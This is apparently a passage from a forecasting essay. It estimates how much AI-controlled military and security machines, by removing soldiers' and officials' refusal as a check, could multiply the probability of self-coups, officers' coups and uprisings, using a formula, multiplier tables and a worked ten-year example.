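The prevented fraction f, the share of otherwise successful seizures that human refusal now stops or deters, limits the multiplier under full replacement to 1/(1 − f). For partial replacement, let r be the share of those prevented seizures that AI would allow to succeed. Of N potential seizures, N(1 − f) succeed now and rfN more would succeed with AI, so

m = 1 + rf/(1 − f)

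| Prevented fraction f | r = 10% | r = 25% | r = 50% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 20 |

r is not the share of soldiers replaced, because a few hundred armed machines under one person's command can matter more than thousands of supply robots. Safeguards lower r, and so do human judges and officials who can still block a plotter.

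For a self-coup in an established democracy, values of f between 0.8 and 0.95 are defensible. The upper value allows a maximum multiplier of 20, about as large as the widest gaps between fragile and stable countries. If one person commands some usable force but the courts and civil service are still human, r might be 10% to 25%. With full replacement, r might be 50% to 100%.

The other ranges come from the benchmarks. An autocrat with obedient machines is most like the rulers of rebel-founded regimes, whose multiplier for successful coups had an interval of 0.12 to 0.66. Where a few officers hold command, the multiplier would be about 2 if every attempt succeeded, and 8 if there were also four times as many attempts. For uprisings, the upper end of the full-replacement range assumes that campaigns now won with the help of defecting soldiers would fail. The lower end assumes an effect as large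 as Soviet backing seems to have had in Eastern Europe.

| Event | Mostly supply and surveillance | Some usable force under one command | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-coup in an established democracy | About 1 | 1.4 to 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Officers' coup, autocrat commands the machines | About 1 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Officers' coup, a few officers command them | About 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 8 |
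| Uprising against an autocrat | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

These ranges are judgements, and those in the middle column are the least certain. The middle range in the second row is 0.5 to 3 because new machines might lower the risk by protecting a ruler, or raise it by provoking officers to act before they lose their troops. The table omits a seizure of power by an AI company's leaders because that risk has to be added as a separate hazard. The top row assumes that the machines obey the president even when an order is illegal.

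The top row also does not suit countries such as China and Russia. Davidson sees a very large risk that rulers there will use AI to remove the remaining checks on their power, because they start in such a strong position. But that would consolidate an existing autocracy, and a forecaster can learn little about its likelihood from a baseline drawn from democracies.

A forecast also requires an assumption about how many years a country spends in each column. If a rich democracy spends four of the next ten years in the first column, four in the second and two in the third, the self-coup multiplier averages 1.6 to 6.8 over the decade. The illustrative country's ten-year probability of a self-coup is then between 0.8% and 3.3%, compared with 0.5% without AI.

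The range should also allow for error in f or r. A forecaster who settles on an average multiplier of 4, but sees a 5% chance that the true multiplier is 100, should report a probability of 3.8% instead of 2.0%. Because this small chance nearly doubles the forecast, the forecaster should explain it separately.

### What a higher value requires

On that schedule, a ten-year average of 21 would require a multiplier of about 91 in the last two years, even if the multiplier were 6 throughout the four middle years. A multiplier of 91 means a hazard of 4.6% a year, more than twice the world average for successful coups since 1950. It also assumes that refusal prevents about 99% of potential seizures today and that AI will remove nearly all of that protection. Otherwise, defending an average of 21 means arguing that full replacement will come much sooner or that AI will create many new plotters.

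Anyone who defends a lasting multiplier above 10 for a single country should give the annual hazard it produces and name real countries that have had a similar hazard. They should also state the prevented fraction they assume and how many deterred plots it implies. That number is easier to believe for a stable democracy than for a country with frequent coups.

The forecaster also has to say who would command the machines, by what date, and which courts, officials or rival forces could still stop them. Those claims can be checked as governments buy equipment and write rules for it. The forecaster should lower r if a legislature divides command of the country's armed robots among several people and makes the division hard to reverse, and raise r if a president gains sole command of an armed automated unit in the capital, even if nearly all the country's soldiers are still human.
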